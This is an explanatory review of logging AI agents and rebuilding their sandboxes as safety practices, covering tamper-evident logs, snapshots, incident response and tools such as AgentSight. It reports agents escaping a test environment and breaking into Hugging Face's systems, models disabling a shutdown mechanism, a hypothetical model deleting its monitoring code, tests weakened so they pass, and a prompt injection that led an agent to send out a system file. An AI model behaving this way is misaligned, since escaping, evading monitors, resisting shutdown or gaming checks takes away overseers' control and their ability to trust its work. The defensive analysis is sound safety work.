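# Logging AI Agents and Rebuilding Their Environments as Safety Practices

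## Agents, sandboxes and the two practices

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out on a computer, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and process customer requests, and a single request can lead to hundreds of actions. Two practices help people find out what an agent did and stop it if necessary. One is logging, which here means keeping a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. The other is building the agent's environment (the files, programs and connections it works with) so that people can easily wipe it, restore it or run it again. Both come from ordinary computer operations. They drew wide attention as safety measures after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems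 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The agent loop

The harness is the program around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools (one runs shell commands, another searches the web), a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to do something such as run a certain command in a certain folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

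The model keeps no memory between requests, so Codex resends the history each time. The prompt therefore contains everything the model has to work with in a given run. The model's actions pass through the harness, which makes the harness the obvious place to keep a record. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the work in the same way, with the model doing the reasoning and the harness executing the tool calls and logging every step.

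*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the record of a short run in which an agent repairs a bug. In the first step, the model's stated thought is that the bug report points to a particular file. The action opens the file, and the observation is the file's contents. The next thought is that a comparison operator is wrong. The agent edits the file and receives a confirmation, then runs the tests to check the repair and receives their output. The run ends with a candidate fix.

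A record like this is called a transcript, and it contains the inputs, the reasoning where it is available, the tool calls and the outputs of one run. Codex keeps the transcript as a list of items, and each tool call shares an identifier with its result so that a reader can match the two. The reasoning appears as a short summary next to encrypted text that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process at once, the harness replaces the earlier items with a shorter list. The prompt is then no longer a full record of the run, and the earlier steps are lost unless someone saved them separately.

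The transcript is one log among several. A log is a time-ordered record of events written by a component of the system, and its vantage point is the place from which that component records. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes harness logs that cover every model call, tool call, memory access and decision branch. The operating system, the network and the cloud provider's control system can also keep logs, which record different events. In the bug example, the transcript shows that the agent ran the tests and what the tests printed. If the tests also wrote a file without printing anything about it, an operating-system log could show the file, but the transcript would not.

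### Containers, virtual machines and what lies outside them

An agent that can run shell commands can also delete files or contact outside servers, so developers usually confine it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Many sandboxes are containers or virtual machines, which differ in whether they share the host machine's kernel, the core of an operating system that controls the disk, memory and network for every program. A container gives the agent its own view of files and processes but uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, and a program called the virtual machine monitor separates it from the host.

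Containers that share a kernel also share its bugs, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for agents. An agent inside a virtual machine would have to break through the virtual machine monitor to reach the host, according to *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. Firecracker, a stripped-down monitor that Amazon uses for its cloud services, starts a virtual machine in the low hundreds of milliseconds, which is fast enough to give every job its own. Other options fall between containers and virtual machines. gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the real one, which slows it somewhat, and Kata Containers runs each container in a light virtual machine. *SideKernel* cautions that security depends on the implementation as well as the design.

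A sandbox also covers only what its builders put inside it. The Codex sandbox applies to the harness's own shell tool, but Bolin points out that tools a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

Few agents could do useful work in complete isolation. A coding agent has to install software packages, and a research agent needs web pages. Operators therefore let many agents share services outside the sandbox, such as a package store that holds copies of public software, a cache of web pages, and a proxy that checks network requests against a set of rules. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes this layout. Each run had its own container, and many runs shared an internal package store and, for some workloads, a web cache outside the containers. In *Tracekit Box*, the proxy also protects secrets such as passwords. The sandbox holds only a placeholder, which the proxy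 replaces with the real value in requests to approved hosts. Shared services weaken isolation because whatever an agent manages to write to one of them stays there after operators wipe the agent's container, and other agents may be able to read it.

### Snapshot, reset, rebuild and replay

In the earlier example of the agent with the bug, the operator could have saved a copy of the container, called a snapshot, just before the agent edited the file.

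If the edit turns out badly, the operator can reset the container by returning it to the snapshot. This restores the file's old contents but also erases everything else that happened in the container since the snapshot, including evidence an investigator might want, so it helps to copy that evidence first. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a small-scale version of the reset, in which a sandbox can hold back a program's file changes, show them to the user, and then keep or discard them when the program exits.

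In a rebuild, the operator throws the container away and makes a new one from a written specification, which lists the operating system version, the packages and the revision of the project's code. If the agent had installed an unwanted program before the operator took the snapshot, a reset would bring that program back, but a rebuild would leave it out, provided that the specification and the source images are sound.

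Another purpose of replay is to reproduce what happened. The operator starts from the snapshot and reruns the recorded steps, such as opening a file, editing it and running the tests, with the same inputs. If the test output matches the transcript, the operator has some reason to trust the transcript. This kind of replay reuses the model's original choices. If the model is asked to choose again instead, the new run may take another path, because a model's output involves chance.

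None of these operations affects anything outside the environment. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) show this limit in a small test in *Agent System Operations*. They ran 32 tasks three times each and planted a wrong decision, such as picking the wrong customer order, in 72 of the 96 runs. Order updates left a permanent audit entry. Repairing runs only after they had failed raised the share with a correct end result from 25 to 99 per cent, but the share that avoided unsafe operations stayed at 50 per cent. Interrupting the agent as soon as a monitor found an anomaly raised that second share to 87.5 per cent. In the remaining failures, the harmful action was already irreversible by the next check.

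### What an investigator has to find out

After an incident, an investigator needs to know what happened, in what order, which agent did it, what it affected, whether it is over, and why the agent did it. Good records are usually enough to answer the first three questions. Wang and colleagues give a sample log from a refund service in which several agents work together. A policy agent approves a refund. Three milliseconds later, the log shows a warning that the agent's output has the wrong field names, and about a third of a second after that, another agent's refund request fails because a field is missing. Without the times and agent names in the log, the agent whose request failed would seem to be at fault. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for agent logging, pointed out that investigators may have to combine several logs when one agent continues the work of another.

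People can miss facts that are in a log. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that is asked to move a medical appointment, on the condition that it keeps the old one until a new slot is certain. It cancels the old appointment first and then finds no new slot. Every tool call returns success, so only a reader who knows the user's condition will see that something went wrong.

It is harder to establish what the agent affected, because a transcript shows the agent's requests and the responses but not the full state of the tools. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe an agent that operates a web browser and whose log consists of screenshots. These may not show whether someone agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. They want developers to keep details of each tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it. Snapshots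 record the state of the sandbox, and comparing the disk before and after reveals changed files that the transcript doesn't mention. For a system that belongs to someone else, the investigator depends on that system's own logs.

To tell whether the incident is over, the operator has to check which runs are still going, which passwords still work and what the agent left behind in shared services. How reliable that check is depends on how much the records cover. Rebuilding removes some of this work, because an operator who discards a container no longer has to prove that it is clean, but the package store still needs checking.

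Records alone seldom show why an agent acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code its company uses to monitor it. If the model was trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately evading oversight, it will get round the filter, and the company needs something stronger and more expensive. The deletion looks the same in both cases. The post lists ten worrying behaviours for which researchers found more benign explanations. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, but stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. A model's written reasoning can offer a clue, though Ezell and colleagues warn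 that it does not always match the reasoning behind the action.

To learn more, the investigator has to put the agent back into the same situation and change something, which is called a counterfactual re-run. Suppose the agent in the bug example had made the tests pass by weakening them. The transcript would show the edit but not whether the agent had misread its task. An investigator could recreate the environment, add one sentence telling the agent to leave the tests alone, and run it many times. If the edits stop, a misunderstanding becomes the more likely explanation. If they continue, a misunderstanding becomes hard to believe.

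Re-running an agent requires more than a log. The Alignment Forum post sets the minimum at the transcript and snapshots of the file system. Ezell and colleagues add the exact model version, the run's settings and random seeds, and access to the model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which covers the reporting of security incidents involving agents, calls for as much as possible of the context (all the text the model could process) throughout the run. The copy may still be imperfect if the agent used a live website or an outside service, which may respond differently a month later. The Alignment Forum post suggests that a language model could simulate the service's replies.

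### Kinds of evidence

Some of the case for the two practices is argument alone, as in *Visibility into AI Agents*. An argument can show why a practice should work and what it assumes, but establishing how often those assumptions hold requires other evidence.

Tests of tools give numerical results. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the monitor caught all 72 planted faults and raised no false alarms in the 24 clean runs. That result is impressive, but the researchers chose the faults and no agent was trying to escape notice. Experiments on behaviour vary an agent's situation and can show what drives its actions there, but they are much weaker at showing that a motive is absent. *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports that reading a model's reasoning and altering its environment are highly effective methods. Its researchers also looked for signs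 that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that took shortcuts in its work, believed it was going against the user's wishes. They built a case that it did not believe this, but could not be confident because other explanations might account for the lack of signs.

Incident reports show what agents and safeguards do in working systems, where nobody chose the faults in advance. But each covers a single case, and the company involved often holds the records and decides who may see them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

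Surveys of deployed agents can show what the products record, or at least what their makers publicly say they record, and legal texts show what developers must record. Neither can show whether anyone has ever caught or stopped an agent by reading those records.

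## Why records and rebuilding should help

The argument for both practices comes from security engineering and predates AI agents. An investigator who has a saved starting point and a full record of what followed can work out what state a system was in at any moment. The investigator can trust that record if nobody could have altered it unnoticed. An operator who can stop and rebuild a system with little effort can reasonably act on a weak suspicion. These benefits depend on conditions, some of which are hard to meet when the system contains an agent.

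### Recovering earlier states

The state of an environment is everything in it that can affect what happens next, such as the files on disk, the contents of memory and the programs that are running. Suppose that the next state depends only on the present state, the agent's action and whatever arrives from outside during that step. In symbols:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t), u(t))

Here s(t) is the state at step t, a(t) is the action, u(t) is the outside input, and F is the rule the computer follows to get from one state to the next. An investigator with a snapshot of s(0) and a record of a(0) and u(0) can compute s(1). Adding a(1) and u(1) gives s(2), and so on to the end of the run, so no one needs to save the states in between.

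Suppose an agent checks an invoice against a spending limit. In the snapshot, a file holds the invoice amount, 100 in a foreign currency. The agent runs a script that fetches the day's exchange rate from an outside service and converts the amount. It then subtracts a discount of 50. Finally, it runs a second script, which compares the result with a limit of 200 and replaces the number in the file with a verdict.

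| Step | Outside input | File afterwards, from a full record | File afterwards, if the rate is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | none | 100 | 100 |
| 1. Convert the amount | a rate of 3 | 300 | 100 × r |
| 2. Subtract the discount | none | 250 | 100 × r − 50 |
| 3. Compare with the limit | none | "over limit" | unknown |

Without the rate, r, the investigator cannot reconstruct any state after the snapshot. If the file survives, its verdict shows that the amount was more than 200, so r was above 2.5, but r could have been 3 or 30. If the true rate that day was 2, the invoice should have passed, and the investigator cannot tell whether the service sent a wrong figure or the script mishandled a right one. If the script never printed the rate, the transcript will not show it, but a network log could. A second snapshot after step 1 would also be enough, since it would contain the 300.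 In general, a missing input prevents accurate reconstruction from that step until the next snapshot.

Besides web pages and messages, outside inputs include clock readings, random numbers and the order in which parallel programs run, so these belong in the record too. The software must also be the same version, or F changes. Randomness in the model's outputs is not a problem, because the record contains the action the model chose. Shared services such as a package store are harder to reproduce, because the investigator needs either the store's full history or a copy of everything each agent read from it.

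Comparing the reconstructed end state with the actual disk is a useful check, because a mismatch means the record is wrong or incomplete somewhere. But a match is weaker evidence than it looks. In the invoice example, a false rate of 4 would lead to the same final file.

Inputs matter especially with agents because the text an agent reads can redirect it. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. If an agent deletes the wrong files, it may have misunderstood a vague request or obeyed a hidden instruction. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that the two are hard to tell apart afterwards without a trace of what the agent saw and decided. Using the open-source agent OpenClaw as its example, the paper proposes recording where each input came from, which tools and extensions the agent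 used, what authority it had and who approved what. The paper doesn't support this design with experiments, and it notes that an attacker's text can end up in the log and distort it.

### Chaining log entries together

If someone has altered the record, the investigator will reconstruct a history that never happened. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addresses a version of this problem, how to prove when someone wrote a digital document. Inventors could rely on lab notebooks with numbered, sewn-in pages because tampering with a page tends to leave marks, but someone can change a digital file without leaving any.

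The solution uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length string that serves as its fingerprint. Computing a fingerprint is easy, but finding two different texts with the same one would take an impractical amount of computing. A time-stamping service issues numbered certificates, each of which includes data from the one before. The service cannot backdate a document, because its certificate would have to fit between certificates that other customers already hold.

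The same idea works for a log. The fingerprint of each entry covers both the entry and the previous fingerprint:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

where e(i) is the entry, h(i) is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. A toy version of H makes the effect easy to follow. Start from zero. For each new entry, multiply the previous fingerprint by 37, add the number in the entry and keep the last three digits.

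| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 becomes "deleted 0 files" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read 12 files | 012 | 012 |
| 2. Deleted 3 files | 447 | 444 |
| 3. Sent 1 message | 540 | 429 |

If someone edits entry 2 but leaves the stored fingerprints alone, the entry and its fingerprint obviously don't match. A more careful forger also recalculates the fingerprints, which become 012, 444, 429 and are consistent with the edited log. The edit can still be detected by comparing the last fingerprint with a copy of the original, 540, stored where the forger cannot reach it. With the toy rule, the forger could still get back to 540 by changing entry 3 to "sent 112 messages". A real hash function prevents this in practice, because finding an entry that produces the right fingerprint would take too long.

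The copy can be published in a newspaper. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used the Haber and Stornetta scheme since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show its then-current hash in the New York Times. Anyone who wanted to rewrite that chain undetected would also have to alter newspapers that people had already bought.

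A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the program that keeps the log writes "deleted 0 files" from the start, the fingerprints come out as 012, 444 and 429, the outside copy is 429, and every later check succeeds. If the program never writes the second entry, the chain goes from 012 to 445 and is just as valid. Entries written since the last outside copy can also be changed without detection. The chain is still useful because it shows that earlier entries have not changed since that copy was made.

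### When the machine or the log keeper is untrustworthy

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, ask how much of a log can survive if an attacker captures the machine that keeps it. Their other paper on the method, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the details. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication code, which nobody can forge without the key. It then runs the key through a one-way function to get the next key and erases the old one.

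An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but cannot compute earlier keys from it, and so cannot forge any of the first 500 entries. The attacker can delete them, but the trusted computer has the starting key and will detect the gap when it next receives the log. But if the takeover happens before the machine has replaced the key, the latest entry is unprotected. If the attacker is an agent, that entry may record the action that let it take over. A harness can reduce this risk by sending each entry to another machine before executing the action.

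Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that the method has limits. After the takeover, the attacker controls what the machine logs. Cryptography also cannot prevent deletion, which requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. (They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.) They note that the problem disappears if a fast and reliable connection to the trusted computer is always available, because the machine can send each entry there immediately. Agents in a data centre usually have such a connection, so copying their entries out immediately is simpler than changing keys and protects more.

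The log keeper, meaning whoever runs the computer that receives the entries, could still be dishonest. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the log keeper is untrustworthy too and might show different versions of the log to different readers. They have the log keeper sign a fingerprint of the whole log each time it adds an entry. The programs that submit entries pass these signed fingerprints to outside auditors, who demand proof that each version of the log extends the previous one. This works only if at least one auditor is honest and the auditors do their job. If the log keeper knows that nobody will check a certain entry, it can change that entry without being caught.

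Checking a plain hash chain is slow because the auditor has to go through the entries one by one. To prove that one event belongs to a log of 80 million, a chain might need an 800-megabyte trace. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needs only 3 kilobytes because it arranges the fingerprints as a tree. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. The proof for one entry needs only the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, and 80 million entries take 27 levels. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, far more than the tool calls of a single agent, so speed is a weak reason to leave this out.

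A dishonest program can still submit false entries or leave entries out. The defence is a second log from another source. If the harness log shows no deletions and the operating system's log shows three, one of them is wrong, and an agent that wanted to hide the deletions would have had to keep them out of both logs. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), the internet engineering community's advice to system administrators, likewise calls for evidence that covers the whole story and not just one perspective.

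Complete logs also create a risk because they contain users' private data and sometimes passwords. To address this, Schneier and Kelsey's design encrypts each entry with a key that depends on its type. A reviewer can then read the permitted types and verify that the other entries are intact without reading them.

### When stopping an agent pays

A trustworthy record is of little use during an incident unless someone acts on it. Suppose that an alarm goes off and the operator has to decide whether to stop the agent. Stopping costs C, in lost work and the time it takes to start again, whether or not the alarm is true. Ignoring a true alarm costs L, and ignoring a false one costs nothing. If p is the chance that the alarm is true, ignoring it costs p × L on average, so stopping pays when

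p × L > C, or p > C/L

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ignoring a true alarm causes a loss L of 100. If stopping the agent causes a loss of 10, the operator should stop it when the alarm has more than a 10 per cent chance of being true. If snapshots and quick rebuilds reduce the loss from stopping to 1, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. At that threshold, one alarm in 100 is true on average, and stopping the agent for all 100 causes the same total loss as ignoring the true one.

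Suppose an alarm is true 4 per cent of the time, and ignoring it costs 4 on average. An operator will ignore it if each stop costs 10, but will stop the agent every time if each stop costs 1. Good records can bring a similar benefit even when stops cost 10. If a quick look at the log clears nine alarms in ten, and the rest have a 40 per cent chance of being true, the operator stops the agent only for those, at an average cost of 1 per alarm. This is the same as when rebuilding lowers the cost of each stop to 1, provided that checking the log costs nothing and the agent does no damage in the meantime. With both a good log and stops that cost 1, the average would fall to about 0.1.

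The formula simplifies real decisions by assuming that stopping prevents all of the damage. If it prevents only half, the 1 per cent threshold doubles to 2 per cent. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, some harmful actions were already irreversible by the time of the next check. C should also include any evidence that the stop destroys. If that evidence is worth 4, C rises to 5 and the threshold to 5 per cent. Frequent stops may also wear out staff, who then ignore alarms or switch them off. The hardest number to estimate is p, because serious incidents are rare and operators have few past cases to use. The calculation also assumes that the agent does not react to alarms, but an agent that can tell what sets one off might avoid doing it.

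The direction of the effect is more dependable than the numbers. As stopping becomes less disruptive, it makes sense to stop on weaker evidence, and eventually to let a program do it without asking a person. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), the current guidance from the US standards agency NIST, suggests that organisations consider automatic containment, and gives halting an infected container as one example. It also recommends that staff be able to choose containment measures themselves, and that organisations consider how disruptive recovery will be when deciding when to start it.

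### What a rebuild leaves in place

A rebuild restores any flaws in the specification. If the agent got out through a bug in an old package or an overly broad permission, the new container has the same flaw. NIST tells organisations to check backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them, and to fix the root causes of an incident before putting the restored system back into use. The second step is harder to follow when rebuilding takes seconds, because a restart may look like a solution even though the cause is still there.

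An intruder may also have a way back in from outside. NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (2016) gives the example of an organisation that restores its directory of user accounts while the attacker still has an account that can manage the directory. The attacker keeps that access however well the recovery went. An attacker who can reach the system that manages all the others also keeps access. An agent that has copied a password, or gained access to the service that creates its containers, could keep its access in much the same way.

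Rebuilding also leaves the model and its instructions unchanged. A fresh container removes a problem caused by a poisoned file in the old one, but a problem caused by the way the model responds to a certain kind of task can recur.

A rebuild also cannot undo effects on outside systems, such as an email the agent has already sent. Irreversible actions need safeguards that apply before the agent acts, through narrow permissions or a requirement that a person approve the step. Li and colleagues therefore treat logging as a complement to preventive controls, not a replacement for them.

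### Saving the evidence first

Easy rebuilding also creates a problem, which Brezinski and Killalea noticed in 2002. Reinstalling an operating system had become much faster, while little had been done to make archiving evidence easier, so the "easy option" of wiping the machine had become more tempting. Containers have made wiping much easier still. An operator can now destroy the environment where an incident happened with a single command, and many systems do this automatically at the end of every run.

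They advise administrators to collect evidence in order of how quickly it disappears. The contents of the processor and memory come first, along with the list of running programs, followed by temporary files, the disk and then logs on other machines. Administrators should not shut the system down until they have finished, because a shutdown loses much of this evidence and an attacker may have changed the shutdown procedure to destroy more. They also should not trust the programs on the affected machine, which the attacker may control. They should copy the disk bit by bit and examine a second copy, since examining the data changes it. They should also record how far the machine's clock is off so that investigators can work out the order of events across several logs.

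A snapshot of the disk alone is not enough, because a program the agent started or a password it obtained may exist only in memory. The copy should also be made from outside the sandbox, using tools the agent has had no chance to tamper with.

This advice seems to conflict with stopping the agent quickly. An agent that keeps running while people collect evidence can do more damage, and NIST gives a similar warning about deliberately leaving an attacker active to watch them. Brezinski and Killalea advise administrators to cut off outside access before collecting evidence, but warn that some malicious programs wipe the evidence when they lose their connection. Sandbox operators can often do better by freezing the container or virtual machine. This keeps the memory intact and halts every program inside, so none can react to a lost connection.

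NIST's 2025 guidance recommends that organisations preserve incident data and protect its integrity, but it does not make this a precondition for recovery, which can begin while the response is still under way. It also notes that a thorough investigation can delay the return to normal. When environments are easy to recreate, an operator can often investigate thoroughly and restore service quickly by keeping the frozen container for the investigators and starting a new one for the users.

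NIST lists the cost of storing the data, along with the hardware and software needed to read it years later, among the things to consider. An operator with thousands of containers may decide to keep only those that set off an alarm. This is risky because the discarded containers may be the ones that would have shown how far an incident had spread. NIST also warns that a superficial search for other affected systems can let an incident continue unnoticed.

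## Tests of logging systems

A second log from another source can expose a false entry in the first, but only if both cover the same event. A log's vantage point mostly determines which events it covers. Developers have built tools that log agents from several vantage points, but they have tested few of these tools thoroughly.

### One installation in four logs

In this invented example, an agent repairing a bug follows the project's instructions and runs a command to install a package called examplelib. The package's setup script changes a start-up file in the container and contacts an outside server. The installer then reports success. The table shows roughly what four logs would contain, though real products vary in what they keep.

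| Field | Harness | Operating-system kernel | Network gateway | Cloud control system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and run | agent 12, run 7 | a process number and its parent's number | the container's network address | the service account "build-agents" |
| Time | when the agent issued the command | when each program started or opened a file | when each request passed through | when the account obtained a token |
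| Exact input to the model | the full prompt, if the harness saves it | none | the prompt, if model traffic passes through and the gateway saves it | none |
| Command | install examplelib | the installer, then the setup script | download of examplelib 2.1, then a request to the outside server | request for access to the package store |
| Result | "successfully installed" | the changed start-up file, among many others | 84 kilobytes delivered | access granted |
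| Credential | usually none | none | sometimes the token's identifier | the account and the token's identifier |

The harness log is the best source for the model's input, so it can show that the idea of installing the package came from the project's instructions. But it reduces the installation to one line of output, which leaves out the changed file and the outside server. The kernel log records both, but it doesn't show why the agent ran the command, and it identifies the process only by a number, which another record has to connect to run 7.

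The gateway log gives the package's version and the server's address. It has no entry for anything that stays inside the container, such as the changed file, or for a package the container already had. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article from the gateway company TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) calls a gateway a good place to record model traffic but concedes that an agent's local tools and any calls that bypass the gateway need logging elsewhere.

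The cloud provider's control system creates machines, sets permissions and issues credentials. Its log contains almost nothing about the installation, but the log becomes important if the token is later used on another machine, because the container's logs would have no entry for that use. If 500 runs share one service account, the control system's log won't show which run obtained the token. An operator can avoid this by giving each run its own short-lived credential.

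Logging tools for agents often leave out permissions and credentials. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 studies, 16 of which propose ways of recording what agents do. It describes three of these as recording information about permissions. Most of the 16 record from inside the agent's own software. The survey names four that record at an outside boundary, such as a gateway or the kernel, and only two that combine outside records with detailed ones from inside.

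### AgentSight

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that links what the model wrote to what the computer then did, without changing the agent's program. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur.

Traffic between an agent and its model is normally encrypted on the network, so AgentSight attaches to the encryption library on the agent's machine and copies prompts just before encryption and the model's responses just after decryption. It also attaches to the kernel to record when a program starts, opens a file or makes a network connection. Because a busy machine produces many of these events, AgentSight tracks which processes started which others and passes on only the events from the agent's program and its descendants.

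AgentSight then matches the two streams. Suppose the model's response contains the command to install examplelib, and a fraction of a second later the kernel reports a new process with "examplelib" among its arguments. AgentSight links them because the process descends from the agent's program, it started within a short window after the response (100 to 500 milliseconds), and the same name appears in both. The response may never mention the setup script, but AgentSight can still trace the script to the agent because it descends from the installer. Finally, a second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, reads the combined record and returns a written judgement and a confidence score.

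To measure the slowdown, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, exploring a code repository took 132.3 seconds instead of 128.0 (3.4 per cent longer), writing code took 23.6 instead of 22.5 (4.9 per cent), and compiling a repository took 92.7 instead of 92.4 (0.4 per cent). The paper claims an overhead of less than 3 per cent because the average is 2.9, but two of the three tasks exceeded 3. It doesn't report how much the runs varied. An agent may take a different path each time, so three runs are enough to suggest that the slowdown is small but too few to measure it precisely. The paper also doesn't report the cost of the second model, which could matter more to an operator than a few seconds.

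The rest of the evaluation consists of three case studies. In the first, an agent had to build a software project whose instructions pointed to a web page with hidden text. The agent obeyed the hidden text and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its task. In the second, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, six coding agents worked on one repository. The log, which contained 3,153 events after merging, showed agents delaying each other because they needed the same files.

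These cases show that the method can work, but not how often. The paper describes one attack and doesn't report how many harmless runs the second model would have flagged, so it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. It also doesn't measure how often the matching step links an action to the wrong response. The planted instructions disguised the theft as part of the build, but the paper describes no attempt to defeat AgentSight itself.

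The paper calls the places where AgentSight records "tamper-proof", but whether that is true depends on the sandbox. An operator can install AgentSight on a container's host, where the agent can't reach it unless it escapes the container. If AgentSight runs inside a virtual machine, an agent that gains administrator rights there could interfere with it.

### AgentTrace

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a Python package that records from inside the agent's software instead. The package puts a wrapper around each public method of the agent's program. When the program calls a method, the wrapper writes an entry with the method's name, a summary of its arguments and the time. It then runs the method and writes a second entry with the duration and a summary of the result, or with the error if the method failed. The entries share an identifier so that a reader can reconstruct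 the run.

AgentTrace sorts its log entries into three groups. Operational entries cover method calls. Cognitive entries contain the model's plans and reasoning, if the model returns them in a marked part of its answer. Contextual entries cover web requests, database queries and other interactions with outside systems. AgentTrace captures these interactions by modifying the Python libraries commonly used for them.

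When the agent installs examplelib, the operational entries would include the shell tool call, and the cognitive entries might include a stated reason. The contextual entries would probably contain nothing about the download, because the installer runs as a separate program outside the modified libraries. Zheng and colleagues object to all logging of this kind because a single shell command can escape it. AlSayyad and colleagues object that tools such as AgentSight do little to connect the agent's reasoning to its actions. That seems overstated, since AgentSight captures the prompts and responses, but AgentTrace stores the reasoning in separate fields, where it is easier to search.

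The AgentTrace paper has no evaluation, so it doesn't show whether the package works well. It claims "minimal overhead" without measuring it, and it describes no test tasks, no attacks and no failures that the tool helped anyone find.

The design also suits debugging better than investigation. Because the entries contain summaries, they could omit the part of a long command that matters. If AgentTrace fails to write an entry, the agent carries on, which keeps a business running but leaves a gap in the record. The paper says that the log files are append-only, but not what would stop another program on the same machine from editing them. AgentTrace can also send its entries to another system, which would reduce that risk.

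### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If two tools record the same event under different field names, someone has to match the names before comparing the records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines formats for recording what software does, is developing common field names for generative AI. Its basic record, the span, gives one operation's start and end times and the larger operation it belongs to. One span might cover the whole bug repair, with smaller spans inside it for each model call and for the install command. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* also covers metrics, such as token counts, and separate event records for a model's input and output text.

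OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires every agent span to name the operation and the model provider. When they are available, the span must also include the agent's identifier, the conversation's identifier and the model's name. Settings and token counts are recommended but not required. The messages to the model, its replies and its system instructions are opt-in, so a program leaves them out unless someone turns them on. The page includes a warning that they are likely to contain private data.

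A log can follow the conventions and still lack the text the model received. A company that wants to know why its chatbot is slow can do without that text, but an investigator would need it to find a prompt injection. The conventions page also has no field for the credential the agent used.

The conventions are unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of five successive versions, including a new name for the provider field and a new way of recording chat history. In May, it found no public timetable for a stable version. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the conventions have since moved to a separate repository. According to Wang, the move happened in June, and on 21 August the new repository was still labelled "Development" and had no official release.

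OpenTelemetry tells developers whose tools already use version 1.36 or earlier not to switch their default output. Old and new formats will therefore both be in use for some time, so an investigator who searches only for the new provider field will miss the older records.

Logs can also use the same names for different things. Wang points out that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry records but disagree about what counts as a model call. The survey by Wang and colleagues finds that tools for converting different logs to one format have the same weakness, and may give different kinds of event the same label.

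### Whether the logs support the conclusions

The survey's main warning is that a detailed log may still lack the evidence for a particular conclusion. The harness log of the examplelib installation shows that the agent ran the command and what it had read beforehand, but it cannot show that the container is clean, no matter how many fields each entry has.

Logging systems often miss what passes between agents. If one agent asks another to install a package, each agent's log may record its own actions in detail, but neither may show who delegated the task or with what authority. Wang and colleagues find that existing tools cover local actions well but these handovers much less consistently. In a study they describe, private data appeared in messages between agents but not in the final output, so an investigator who read only the output would have missed the leak.

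Some tools also complicate the record by adding inferences to it. The survey describes one that reconstructs an agent's probable reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may help a reader form hypotheses, but it is the tool's inference, and a different tool or setting might produce a different one. The survey recommends that future formats label each item as observed, summarised or inferred, and keep the source records with it. Investigators could reasonably insist on this already, particularly when a company presents a reconstructed account of its own incident.

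Many of the methods the survey reviews are meant to find the step at which a failed run went wrong. Most of them infer it from the run itself, from similar runs or from past diagnoses. According to the survey, these methods can identify a plausible cause, but it takes a counterfactual re-run to show whether changing that step would have prevented the failure. The survey lists a few methods that use re-runs, and notes that costs, outside services and irreversible actions can rule them out.

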